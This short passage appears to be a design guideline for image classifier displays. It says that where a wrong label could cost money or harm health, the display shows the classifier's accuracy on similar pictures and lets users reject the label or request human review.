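If a wrong label could cost the user money or harm their health, the display should show how often the classifier is right on similar pictures, in addition to the region. It should also let the user easily reject the label or ask a person to check it.
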